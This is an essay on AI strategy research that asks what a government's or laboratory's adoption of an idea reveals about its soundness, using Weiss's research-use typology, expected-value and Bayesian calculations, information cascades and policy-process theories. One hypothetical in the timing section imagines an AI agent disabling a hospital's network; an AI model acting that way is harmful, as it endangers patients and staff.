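# Influence and correctness in AI strategy research: what adoption says about whether an idea is sound

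## What it means for a strategic idea to be influential, and to be correct

AI strategy research is the study of what governments, AI laboratories and funders should do about advanced AI. Its researchers work in universities, think tanks, small non-profit institutes and the laboratories themselves. They mostly produce advice, such as which laws to pass, which safety work to fund, or what conditions a system should meet before it is released. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, in an essay arguing for more of this work, define strategy research as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. For AI strategy, they take that goal to be lowering existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its long-term prospects. Others also use the term for less extreme stakes.

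A strategic idea is a piece of such advice together with the reasons for it. One example is the idea that governments and laboratories should slow the race to build advanced AI. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) gives the reasoning in *AI Governance*: developers who think they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety so that they can build and deploy sooner. Anyone who turns this reasoning into advice is claiming at least that developers in a race do skimp on safety, that some agreement or rule would slow them down, and that a slower field would be safer. The last claim fails if, say, only the careful developers sign the agreement.

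Advice about the AI race is hard to test. Dafoe contrasts AI governance with research on COVID-19 vaccines, where the problem is well defined and everyone knows what a useful answer looks like. A vaccine trial also has thousands of participants, a placebo group, and results within months. The results of advice about the AI race may come decades after the advice, and only once, since there is only one arrival of advanced AI to manage. There is also no comparison case. If the great powers sign a treaty and no disaster follows, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't signed.

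AI strategy researchers openly acknowledge how little they know. Rozendal and his co-authors quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning that nobody can tell whether a given step would help or harm. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was run in late 2022 because its organisers saw a lack of strategic clarity as a key bottleneck for the field. It asked 229 people whom they thought knowledgeable how they would feel about funding for each of 53 candidate goals, and 107 replied. *Components of strategic clarity* describes the same uncertainty and adds that this research community thinks of itself as an impact-focused project. People who want impact but cannot see whether their advice works will naturally look at whether anyone takes it. Adoption is visible early,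 for example when a law passes, a company publishes a policy or a funder makes a grant.

### Four terms

Influence is the difference an idea makes to what decision-makers believe or do. Adoption is narrower than influence and means a decision-maker's commitment to act on an idea, in a law, a company policy or a funding decision. An idea is correct if its claims are true, including its claim about what acting on it would achieve. It is sound if the reasoning and evidence justified its conclusion, given what anyone could know at the time.

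An idea can have any one of these and lack the other three. Some invented cases:

- Influence: a false and baseless rumour about a rival state's secret AI programme, with advice to match it, frightens a cabinet for months and leads to no decision.
- Adoption: a ministry has settled, for budget reasons, on merging two offices into an AI agency. It finds a slapdash report that recommends such an agency, cites it, and ends up with an agency that achieves nothing. The merger was coming anyway, so the report made no difference.
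- Soundness: an analyst works from the best cost figures in existence, concludes that only a handful of firms will ever be able to build dangerous systems, and advises regulating those firms alone. Nobody reads the analysis, and then a cheaper training method proves it wrong.
- Correctness: an anonymous forum post hits on the right safeguard for a silly reason and disappears unread.

The distinction between soundness and correctness is the easiest to overlook. Someone who bets at even odds that a fair die won't come up six has reasoned well, but will still lose one time in six. Rolling the die repeatedly can show who reasons well. But the correctness of an idea about advanced AI may stay unknown for as long as it matters, so in practice people have to judge whether the idea is sound and estimate the probability that it is correct.

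### What decision-makers do with research

Influence is hard to interpret because officials use research in several different ways, and only some of them have much to do with whether the research is good. The standard account comes from Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who studied why governments commission so much research and seem to act on so little of it. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) sets out seven ways of thinking about use, which later writers usually reduce to three.

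An official can use research to make a decision, as when an agency reads a comparison of two designs for a safety test and picks the one that did better. Scholars call this instrumental use. An official can also use research to understand a problem, which is called conceptual use or, in Weiss's word, "enlightenment". For example, a minister who had thought of AI as an industrial opportunity may start to think of it as a race with safety costs, which influences many later decisions without settling any of them. Officials can also use research to justify a decision they have already made. A government that wants a domestic AI industry for the sake of jobs may cite a paper on strategic competition in support of its plan. Romsdahl (2005), in *When Do Environmental Decision Makers Use Social Science?*, found all three uses in her review of the literature, and also found that officials sometimes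 use research as a reason to put off deciding.

Weiss thought that research was used far more often for understanding than for anything else. In *Carrie Conaway recommends*, Conaway highlights a line from Weiss's 1977 article saying that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, her 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, Weiss reported that the results of a single study rarely change the programme under study. General ideas from research do reach policymakers, through their staff, expert commissions, newspapers, interest groups and the loose networks of people who follow an issue for years. By the time such an idea matters to a decision, everyone involved may take it for granted.

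Dafoe gives the example of H. G. Wells, who in 1913 imagined atomic bombs and sketched how they would affect relations between states. His work later helped the physicist Leo Szilard, among others, to see in advance that a world with such weapons would need global control to avoid an arms race. No government adopted any of Wells's ideas, yet it would be odd to say that he had no influence.

Influence is hard to measure. Weiss argues that many decisions have no identifiable moment. Small steps in different offices close off options until a policy exists, and people see only afterwards that they had decided something. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls "use" elusive. Adoption leaves a document behind, which is probably the main reason people count adoptions when they want to know about influence.

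One way to tell whether a use of research can reflect its quality is to ask whether the official would have acted differently if the work had been worse. Officials who use research to decide or to understand might have, because a reader who spots a bad argument may choose otherwise or keep the old view. But when officials use research to justify a settled decision, that use doesn't reflect its quality, because they would have cited a worse paper, or a different one, and done the same thing.

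Weiss lists mobilising support among the functions of research, in which advocates who have already made up their minds use findings to win over other people. Her example is an evaluation suggesting that work requirements both move people off welfare and give them the independence they want, a result that could bring liberals and conservatives together. She also observes that a group whose case rests on faulty data or flawed analysis is easier to defeat in debate. If that is right, the quality of research matters a little even when the advocate doesn't care about it. But it matters through undecided listeners, who use the research to make up their minds, so it has no effect where everyone has already decided.

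Even when people use an idea to make decisions or understand a problem, its influence doesn't necessarily reflect its quality. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project during the war, did much to persuade US decision-makers that their country would keep its nuclear monopoly for a long time. This was conceptual influence, but the Soviet Union proved the belief false by testing a bomb in 1949. Dafoe attributes the belief's success to Groves's monopoly on information about nuclear weapons and the world's nuclear supplies, which made it hard for others to check.

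According to Romsdahl, the most heavily used research tends to come from inside the agency, to fit what officials see as the agency's interests, and to support decisions they have made on other grounds. An official could choose research for all three features without asking whether its findings were true, though an agency's own researchers may be excellent and their work may be the most relevant.

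Interviews with US state legislators complicate the three-way scheme further. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* draws on interviews conducted between 2015 and 2017 with 123 legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, 32 more whom colleagues had nominated as exemplary users of research, and 13 other insiders such as governors and lobbyists. Legislators often mentioned uses that existing theories had missed or barely noticed. They used research to build a reputation among colleagues for knowing a subject, to educate constituents and the press, to ask questions (including ones meant to embarrass an opponent), and to move debate away from political posturing. Reputation matters most for judging adoption, because colleagues who trust a knowledgeable member may accept that member's explanation without further persuasion, and a majority of votes can then depend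 on one person's reading of one study.

### Putting influence and correctness in one formula

Influence and correctness are both worth having, and it is tempting to add them up, as if a very influential idea could make up for being a bit less likely to be right. A small formula shows why this goes wrong:

value = added chance of adoption × (chance correct × gain − chance wrong × loss)

The added chance of adoption is how much more likely a decision-maker is to commit to the policy because the research exists. It is the part of influence that affects action. If a government would have done the same thing anyway, the added chance is zero, however often ministers cite the paper. Gain is how much better things go if decision-makers act on the idea and it is correct, and loss is how much worse things go if they act on it and it is wrong. Both are measured against what would have happened otherwise.

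Suppose adopting a correct idea gains 10 units and adopting an incorrect one loses 10. Idea A adds 20 percentage points to the chance of adoption and is 60% likely to be correct. Its expected value if adopted is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so the value of its influence is 0.2 × 2 = +0.4. Idea B adds 60 points but is only 45% likely to be correct. Its expected value if adopted is 0.45 × 10 − 0.55 × 10 = −1, so the value of its influence is 0.6 × −1 = −0.6. Making B more influential makes this worse. If B added 90 points instead of 60, the value would fall to −0.9.

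Influence multiplies an idea's expected result, whether good or bad, but cannot turn a bad result into a good one or the reverse. Whether the result is positive or negative depends on whether the idea's chance of being correct is above a threshold of loss ÷ (gain + loss), which is 50% when the stakes are equal. If more work by B's authors really raised its chance of being correct from 45% to 55%, its expected value would go from −0.6 to +0.6 with the same reach.

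Equal stakes are only a convenience, and the answer depends on them heavily:

| | Added chance of adoption | Chance correct | Value if gain 10, loss 10 | Value if gain 30, loss 10 | Value if gain 10, loss 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 20 points | 60% | +0.4 | +2.8 | −1.2 |
| Idea B | 60 points | 45% | −0.6 | +4.8 | −7.2 |

When the upside is three times the downside, B is the better idea to promote even though it is probably wrong. A cheap precaution against a large disaster can be an example. When the downside is three times the upside, both ideas are harmful on average, and the popular one does six times as much harm. Rozendal and his co-authors warn of this kind of case, in which uninformed action on existential risk may backfire in ways that are hard to predict and reverse.

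The formula treats the chance of being correct as a fixed number, but adoption might itself be a reason to revise it. The size of the revision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable adoption is if the idea is sound than if it is unsound. The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a gain. Weiss, following the evaluation theorist Lee Cronbach, says this is not so for most real policy, because where several parties with different interests have a say, "there can be no single correct decision", and good research helps them negotiate. This is a fair point, but it applies more to the gain and loss figures than to correctness. A laboratory and a trade union may rank the same result differently, but whether a treaty would slow development is a factual question, and both can be wrong about it.

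### The case for caring about influence anyway

Correct research that nobody uses scores zero, because the first term is zero. Once an idea is above the threshold, extending its reach can add as much value as making it more likely to be correct, so a researcher with a good idea should be willing to explain it to people in government. Idea A's value doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8, if either its added chance of adoption rises from 20 points to 40 or its chance of being correct rises from 60% to 70%.

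A deeper objection is that truth was never the only proper standard for applied work. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines how scientific information reached decision-makers in water management, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasting, and concludes that the information needs three attributes. Salience is relevance to the choices someone faces. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much. Credibility is whether the user finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is whether the user sees the process behind it as fair and as having considered different people's concerns. Information that lacks any one of these tends to go unused. The parties to the biodiversity convention, for example, largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which pursued questions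 that interested them little. Improving one attribute can also weaken another, since involving officials early makes the questions more relevant but can make the answers look political. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) suggests that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three together. *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts, 2016), which looks at research on the benefits people get from nature, singles out legitimacy as the most important.

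Some of this is part of correctness. Advice is worse if it answers the wrong question or overlooks what a policy would do to people nobody consulted, and a fair process is one way to catch such mistakes. But Cash and his co-authors say explicitly that different audiences judge the three attributes by different standards. People who cannot assess the science themselves go by who took part and which organisation backed it. They are also more likely to find information credible when others already do. The framework therefore describes how research comes to be taken seriously, and an idea can pass all three tests with its audience and still be false.

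Dafoe's objection goes further, because he doubts that most of the value lies in the written proposal. He calls the usual view the product model, in which funders pay for research to get answers to specific questions. He contrasts it with a field-building model, and guesses that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product. Researchers become more competent, experts from other disciplines join in, junior people get training and jobs, and thoughtful people gain the authority to be heard later. His example is the attempt at international control of nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946, which depended on bargains, personalities and technical details that no one could have planned for. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical gifts of people like Robert Oppenheimer and narrowly survived Groves. Bernard Baruch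 then distorted it and argued for it poorly. Dafoe expects that any blueprint for controlling AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, but that the people who tried to write it would still be better prepared when the moment came.

If he is right, counting adopted proposals misses most of what the research is for. But the 80% is one experienced person's estimate, and he offers no calculation for it. He also says that the product model fits better as problems become urgent and need a written solution, and he was writing in September 2020, before the European Commission had proposed its AI Act. More important, the formula also applies to field-building. Authority and access, which Groves had more of than almost anyone, raise the added chance of adoption for everything an expert goes on to recommend, including mistakes.

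## How to calculate what adoption says about soundness

Adoption is evidence that an idea is sound only if decision-makers are more likely to adopt a sound idea than an unsound one. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely, and Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the exact amount. The rule is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 40% chance is odds of 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67.

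odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a government receives 1,000 proposals about AI, of which 400 are sound. It adopts 15% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, which comes to 60 of each. The likelihood ratio is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, so adoption raises the odds of soundness from 0.67 to 1. Someone who knows only that this government adopted a proposal should therefore raise their confidence that it is sound from 40% to 50%. The government favours sound ideas, but half of what it adopts is unsound because it had more unsound proposals to choose from.

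The 880 proposals that the government turned down include 340 sound ones, or 39%, so a refusal lowers confidence that a proposal is sound only from 40% to 39%. The change is small because the government refuses sound and unsound proposals at similar rates, 85% and 90%. A refusal is stronger evidence where adoption is common. If the government adopted 90% of sound proposals and 60% of unsound ones, the ratio for adoption would still be 1.5, but a refusal would lower confidence from 40% to 14%. Most advice about advanced AI probably has a low chance of adoption whether it is good or bad, so a refusal is weak evidence against it, and silence from an office that never opened the document is no evidence at all.

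These figures are about soundness, but the value of an idea's influence depends on the chance that it is correct. Suppose that 70% of sound ideas and 30% of unsound ones turn out correct, and that adoption is evidence of correctness only because it is evidence of soundness. Before adoption, the chance that the idea is correct is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%. Adoption raises the chance that it is sound from 40% to 50%, which raises the chance that it is correct by only four points, to 50%. That is just enough to break even when the gain and the loss are equal.

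### What makes the ratio larger or smaller

The adopter's skill at judging analysis matters most when adoption depends on that judgement. Imagine an official who approves 80% of the sound proposals she reads and 20% of the unsound ones. If the government adopted everything she approved, sound proposals would be adopted four times as often as unsound ones, and adoption would raise confidence that a proposal is sound from 40% to 73%. Suppose money and politics then block nine in ten of the proposals she approves, whatever their quality. The adoption rates fall to 8% and 2%, but the ratio is still 4, so a low adoption rate does not by itself make adoption weaker evidence.

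Adoption is weaker evidence of soundness when some adoptions skip her judgement. Suppose the government also adopts another 5% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones because they suit a decision it has already made. The adoption rates become 13% and 7%, the ratio drops to 1.9, and adoption raises confidence from 40% to only 55%. The ratio can even fall below 1, because unsound proposals may be easier to sell when they leave out the costs. If the government adopts 10% of sound proposals and 15% of unsound ones, an adoption should lower confidence from 40% to 31%.

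The strength of this evidence also depends on the stakes. A ministry may adopt a cheap precaution against a disaster when it is only 30% confident that the underlying idea is sound, so its decision shows only that it didn't find the idea hopeless. If a ministry wants to be 90% sure before it acts, its adoption is much stronger evidence for the idea, and its refusal is much weaker evidence against it.

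According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning that many well-placed people agree with you should probably raise your confidence, provided that they are more confident than you were. That condition seems right when everyone has looked at the same evidence, but it is too strict when they have looked at different evidence. Suppose two analysts start at 40% confidence in an idea, and each finds a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each moves to 50%. When they share their evidence, both should move to 60%, even though neither was more confident than the other.

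Decision-makers sometimes have evidence beyond the published argument. A government may have intelligence about a rival's AI programme, and a laboratory may have unpublished results from testing its own models. Such evidence can make their adoption of an idea more informative about its soundness than the published argument would suggest. It also makes their mistakes harder to catch, as with General Groves's mistaken forecast of a long American nuclear monopoly.

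The ratio also depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose an analyst has checked a proposal's argument and is 70% confident that it is sound before a laboratory adopts it. If the laboratory's staff read the same document and looked for the same mistakes, they would miss whatever she missed. Among proposals that pass her check, they might adopt 20% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. The ratio is then 1, and she should stay at 70%. If the staff also ran internal tests, they might adopt 20% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. The ratio is then 2, and she should go up to 82%. The adoption is new evidence for her only to the extent that the staff knew something she didn't. A journalist who has never read the proposal can learn more from the same news, because the staff's reading of the document is also new information to him.

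### Several adopters

When several governments adopt the same idea after separate reviews, their ratios multiply. Five adopters with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which raises confidence from 40% to about 84%. But if one government reviewed the idea and the other four copied it, as legislators sometimes copy one another's bills, confidence should rise only to 50%.

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves this for a non-expert deciding which experts to believe. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement has its own likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the follower agrees with the guru when the claim is true, divided by the chance that the follower agrees when the claim is false. A blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1. Someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds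 no evidence, as long as the percentage is the same for true claims and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

He says a second believer can add evidence in two ways. One is to reach the conclusion by a separate route, as when two scientists run independent experiments. The other is to start from someone else's reasons, look for objections they never considered, and agree only after answering those objections. So governments can learn about an idea from each other and still provide some extra evidence. Suppose four governments see a fifth adopt an idea, and each does a quick check of its own and follows 60% of the time if the idea is sound and 50% of the time if it isn't. If their checks are independent, each of the four adoptions has a ratio of 1.2, and all five together raise confidence from 40% to 67%, which is well below 84% but above 50%.

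Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's argument, saying that its underlying principle is not true in general and that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can be informative, for example when a government copies only neighbours who test their policies carefully. Such a government will tend to follow sound ideas more often than unsound ones, so its choice of whom to copy is some evidence for the idea, at least to an observer who doesn't know which neighbours are careful. Goldman's formula can handle this, because the government is not equally likely to follow sound and unsound ideas. But knowing that a government copied an idea isn't enough to set the ratio to 1, because the ratio also depends on how the government chose what to copy.

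Observers rarely know who copied whom. *Belief dependence* (2019) offers a test that doesn't require this knowledge, which is whether anyone could have predicted that these people would reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain beforehand, their shared belief provides only as much evidence as one person's belief would. By this test, the signatures of five governments that always vote together on technology count as one signature, even if each government has done extensive analysis of its own.

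Counting adopters also leaves out the governments that considered the idea and turned it down. One refusal hardly matters, but many do. In the example of five independent adopters, where governments adopt 15% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones, confidence falls from 84% to 68% if another 15 governments independently reviewed the idea and refused. If 45 refused, it falls to 28%, which is lower than the 40% it started from, because five adoptions out of 50 is the rate to expect for an unsound idea, while a sound one should have had seven or eight. Nobody can tell whether five adoptions should raise or lower their confidence without knowing how many countries considered the policy.

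### When each adopter watches the ones before

People can end up copying those who decided before them even when everyone is rational, has some evidence of their own and has no wish to conform. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how. In its basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else can see, which is right with probability p. Each also sees what everyone before them decided, but not why.

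Suppose the deciders are the heads of AI regulators in different countries, all considering the same safety rule, and their signals are right 60% of the time. The terms come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of this research by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021).

- Ann goes first and has only her own signal. She adopts the rule if the signal is favourable and refuses it otherwise, so anyone watching can work out what her signal was.
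- Bob sees Ann adopt. If his signal is also favourable, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, it cancels hers exactly, which leaves him at 50%, and he tosses a coin.
- Carol sees that Ann and Bob both adopted. If the rule is good, this happens 48% of the time. (Ann adopts with probability 0.6, and Bob then adopts with probability 0.8, because he always follows a favourable signal and half the time adopts despite an unfavourable one.) If the rule is bad, it happens 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the time. The ratio is 48 ÷ 28 = 1.71. Even if Carol's own signal is unfavourable, which has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, the two together come to 1.14, and she is 53% confident that the rule is good. So she adopts whatever her signal is.
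- Dan realises that Carol would have adopted anyway, so he learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was and does the same thing, and so does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier decisions and ignore their own information. Two initial refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If Ann and Bob make opposite choices, their signals must have been opposite, so Carol ignores both choices and the process starts again with her.

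If the rule is good, the first two decisions start the right cascade 48% of the time and the wrong one 28% of the time. The other 24% of the time, they start no cascade and the process begins again. The cascade is therefore right 48 ÷ (48 + 28) = 63% of the time. Bikhchandani and his co-authors give the general formula as p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)], which for p = 0.6 is 0.96 ÷ 1.52, also 63%. The chance that ten people decide without starting a cascade is below 0.1%.

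Ann alone would be right 60% of the time, so a hundred regulators watching each other do only three percentage points better. If 101 regulators with the same signals voted without watching each other, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In the cascade, nearly all of those signals stay private. An outsider who starts out 50% confident in the rule should move to 60% when Ann adopts it and to 63% when Bob does, then ignore later adoptions. The signals are about whether the rule is worth adopting, so 63% is the chance that the rule is correct, not that it is sound.

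A prestigious first mover can make a cascade slightly less likely to be right. If Ann's signal is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, Bob should follow her even when his own signal disagrees, and so should everyone after him. The cascade then rests on one signal and is right 61% of the time instead of 63%. Bikhchandani and colleagues report in the review that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still use similar voting orders. Voting in this order stops junior judges from deferring to senior ones.

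These cascades are also easy to break, because everyone knows how little evidence is behind them. A single new piece of public evidence, even one slightly weaker than a private signal, can make the next person use their own judgement again. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate how much this helps when private signals are right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, the cascade is right 81% of the time. With an average of one public release per 1,000 decisions, the group is in the right cascade 86% of the time by the thousandth decision. With an average of ten, it is 98%. Published test results should therefore improve a long run of adoptions far more than additional adopters would.

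A possible real case in the same paper is hybrid seed corn in a New Mexico village of 84 growers. The corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. Anyone judging the seed by its 1947 adoption rate would have missed its taste, which mattered most to the people eating it. Refusals can spread too. The 2021 review cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. Similarly, when one ministry after another has rejected a proposal, only one or two of them may have assessed it for themselves.

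Some details of this deliberately simple model affect its result. If people whose evidence was evenly balanced always followed their own signal, instead of flipping a coin as Bob does, the eventual cascade would be right 69% of the time rather than 63%. The result depends more on the choice being yes-or-no. Someone who chooses an amount, such as the size of a safety budget, will usually choose a slightly different amount if their private evidence is slightly different, so later deciders can keep learning from the amounts. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades don't form when actions respond to private evidence in this way. A government's choice of budget therefore reveals much more of what it thinks than its decision to sign a treaty.

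Unlike Ann and Bob, governments also explain their decisions. If the explanations are honest and detailed, later governments can see the evidence as well as the decision, and in the model this is enough for people to settle on the right choice eventually. But an explanation that only cites earlier adopters gives later governments no new evidence.

### Why the appealing ideas can look worse

People mostly compare ideas that they have heard of, and this can create a pattern that doesn't exist among ideas in general. Suppose that there are 400 proposals. Half are sound and half are appealing, and appeal has nothing to do with soundness, so there are 100 of each combination. A proposal becomes prominent if it is sound or appealing or both:

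| | Sound | Unsound | Share of prominent ideas that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing | 100, all prominent | 100, all prominent | 50% |
| Unappealing | 100, all prominent | 100, none prominent | 100% |

Among prominent ideas, half of the appealing ones are sound, the same share as among all proposals. All of the unappealing ones are sound, because an unappealing idea can become prominent only by being sound. Someone who reads only prominent work will notice that the appealing ideas are less reliable, and may wrongly conclude that appeal corrupts research.

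Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. In a 2020 textbook, McElreath uses it to explain why the most newsworthy science can seem the least trustworthy. He argues that this requires only that the people who select grant proposals or papers care about both qualities. An online reworking of his chapter, *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, includes a simulation of 200 grant proposals with random, unrelated scores for newsworthiness and trustworthiness. Among the 10% of proposals with the highest combined scores, the correlation between the two is −0.77, so proposals that score high on one have a strong tendency to score low on the other.

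The effect depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI strategy. It requires that soundness helps ideas become prominent. If appeal alone made ideas prominent, every prominent idea would be appealing and half would be sound, the same share as among all ideas. The 100% figure also requires that no idea becomes prominent without being sound or appealing. If a fifth of the ideas that are neither became prominent through luck or a contact in government, 83% of the unappealing prominent ideas would be sound.

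More important, the pattern appears only if appeal can make up for a lack of soundness. Suppose instead that each quality doubles an idea's chance of becoming prominent, so that the chance is 5% for an idea with neither quality, 10% for an idea with one and 20% for an idea with both. Two-thirds of the appealing prominent ideas are then sound, and so are two-thirds of the unappealing ones. The pattern disappears even though decision-makers and readers still care about both qualities. Popularity is therefore a reason to doubt an idea only if there is some reason to think that ideas like it can become prominent through appeal alone.

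A dull technical standard with no natural supporters is unlikely to be adopted unless someone is convinced that it works. A proposal that promises jobs, national prestige and safety can be adopted for several other reasons, so its adoption is usually weaker evidence that it is sound.

### The objection that the ratios are made up

Nobody has measured how often governments or laboratories adopt sound and unsound ideas about advanced AI, so any calculation has to use invented numbers. Such a calculation is of very little use for finding out that a particular idea is, say, 53% likely to be sound. It is more useful for checking an argument that somebody has already made. Anyone who says that an idea is probably right because a government adopted it is assuming, knowingly or not, that governments adopt sound ideas some number of times more often than unsound ones. Working backwards from the conclusion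 with Bayes' rule shows how large that ratio has to be.

The statistician I. J. Good used this approach on extrasensory perception (ESP), where believers and sceptics would never agree on a starting probability. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) describes his example, in which a person correctly guesses every digit in a random series. For six digits, the chance of doing this by luck is one in a million. If a person with ESP would always guess right, then a sceptic who still thinks ESP is less likely than not must have started with odds below one in a million. The calculation gives the sceptic a specific number to defend, and can do the same for a believer, but it doesn't settle whether ESP exists.

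For adoption, the number to defend is usually the ratio:

| Confidence before adoption | Ratio needed to reach 70% | Ratio needed to reach 80% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.3 | 16 | 36 |
| 40% | 3.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6 |

Someone who was 40% confident in a proposal, and is 80% confident now that a government has adopted it, must think the government is six times as likely to adopt a sound proposal as an unsound one. If it adopts 15% of sound proposals, for example, it must adopt only 2.5% of unsound ones. The person should be able to explain what makes this government so good at telling them apart. If they think the ratio is only 1.5, they would have needed to be 73% confident before the adoption to be 80% confident now. Most of their confidence would then come from something else, and they should say what it is.

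*The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) goes further by comparing the assumption that comes out of a backwards calculation with outside evidence, such as data from a replication study. For ordinary policies, records of what governments did after testing them allow a rough comparison. For AI strategy, people can at least argue about what determines the ratio, such as who read the analysis, what they knew that the public didn't, and whether they would have done the same thing without it. Two people who disagree about all this may put the ratio for the same adoption at 1 and at 3. If both start out 40% sure the idea is sound, the first stays at 40% and the second goes up to 67%. Neither could use this adoption to justify being 90% sure.

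## Why political scientists think ideas get adopted

People who assign different likelihood ratios to the same adoption disagree about why the government acted. Political scientists have studied that question for decades, mostly in health care, transport, welfare and pollution, and many of their explanations have little to do with whether the idea was right. Five of these explanations matter for AI strategy: the idea came along at a good moment, it suited what people in power already believed, it came from someone they trusted, it was simple, or it was useful to groups that wanted different things. A sound idea can have all five advantages, but they still affect what an observer can learn from its adoption, and not always for the worse.

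### Timing

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport policy. He wanted to know why a proposal that everyone had ignored for years would suddenly get a hearing. He concluded in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that three processes run side by side, mostly independently. Officials notice problems when a statistic gets worse or a disaster happens. Specialists propose, criticize and combine policies. Politics changes with elections, public mood and lobbying campaigns. Kingdon called these the problem, policy and politics streams.

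Occasionally a pressing problem, a finished proposal and a willing government coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window, and it usually closes soon. Someone also has to use it, usually a policy entrepreneur who has promoted a proposal for years and now presents it as the answer to the problem everyone is talking about. Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's network and the prime minister wants a response within two weeks. Nobody can design a licensing scheme that quickly, so the government introduces a bill based on one that an adviser wrote three years ago because she was worried about bioweapons.

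The link between a proposal and the problem it is meant to solve can be loose. Kingdon describes how supporters of mass transit promoted it as a cure for traffic congestion, then for pollution, and then for the energy shortage. Mass transit may well help with all three. But the argument that gets a proposal adopted is the one that fits the concerns of the time, and it may not be the one that convinced the supporters.

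Lucky timing does not change the likelihood ratio if it raises the adoption rates of sound and unsound proposals by the same factor. Haste lowers the ratio because officials have less time to find mistakes. Suppose a ministry normally adopts 4% of sound proposals and 2% of unsound ones, a ratio of 2. In the month after a disaster, it adopts 40% of sound proposals and 32% of unsound ones, a ratio of 1.25. An observer who is 40% confident that a proposal is sound should become 57% confident if the ministry adopts it in normal times, but only 45% confident if the ministry adopts it after the disaster. A ministry like this adopts many of its proposals after disasters, when adoption is weaker evidence that a proposal is sound.

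### Political fit

Paul Sabatier, who set out his theory in 1988 and later developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith, divided the people in a policy field into a few advocacy coalitions. A coalition includes politicians, officials, researchers, lobbyists and journalists who share basic beliefs and work together for ten years or more. Its members will change their minds about details, such as where to set a threshold, but they hardly ever give up their core beliefs about how serious the problem is or whether government should deal with it.

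These core beliefs affect how coalition members judge evidence. Members who like a new study's conclusion accept it after a quick read, while those who dislike it look for flaws. Members also influence each other. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates*, by Leifeld and Brandenberger, explains how coalitions form and last by examining how participants in a debate adopt beliefs from one another. Endorsements from ten coalition members may therefore be much weaker evidence for a study than endorsements from ten separate readers. The coalition in power then adopts the ideas its members have accepted in this way.

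Governments scrutinize proposals unevenly, so some adoptions are better evidence of soundness than others. Imagine a government that adopts 30% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones when it likes their politics, but 6% and 1% when it doesn't. Sound proposals are then 1.5 times as likely as unsound ones to be adopted if the government likes them, and 6 times as likely if it dislikes them. For someone who was 40% confident that a proposal was sound, its adoption should raise that confidence to 50% if the government liked it and 80% if the government disliked it. Similarly, a costly safety rule adopted by a party that campaigned against regulation is better evidence than the same rule adopted by a party that promised it, unless the first party adopted it only in exchange for a coalition partner's support. A government's refusal of a proposal it dislikes is very weak evidence that the proposal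 is unsound, because it rejects nearly all such proposals anyway.

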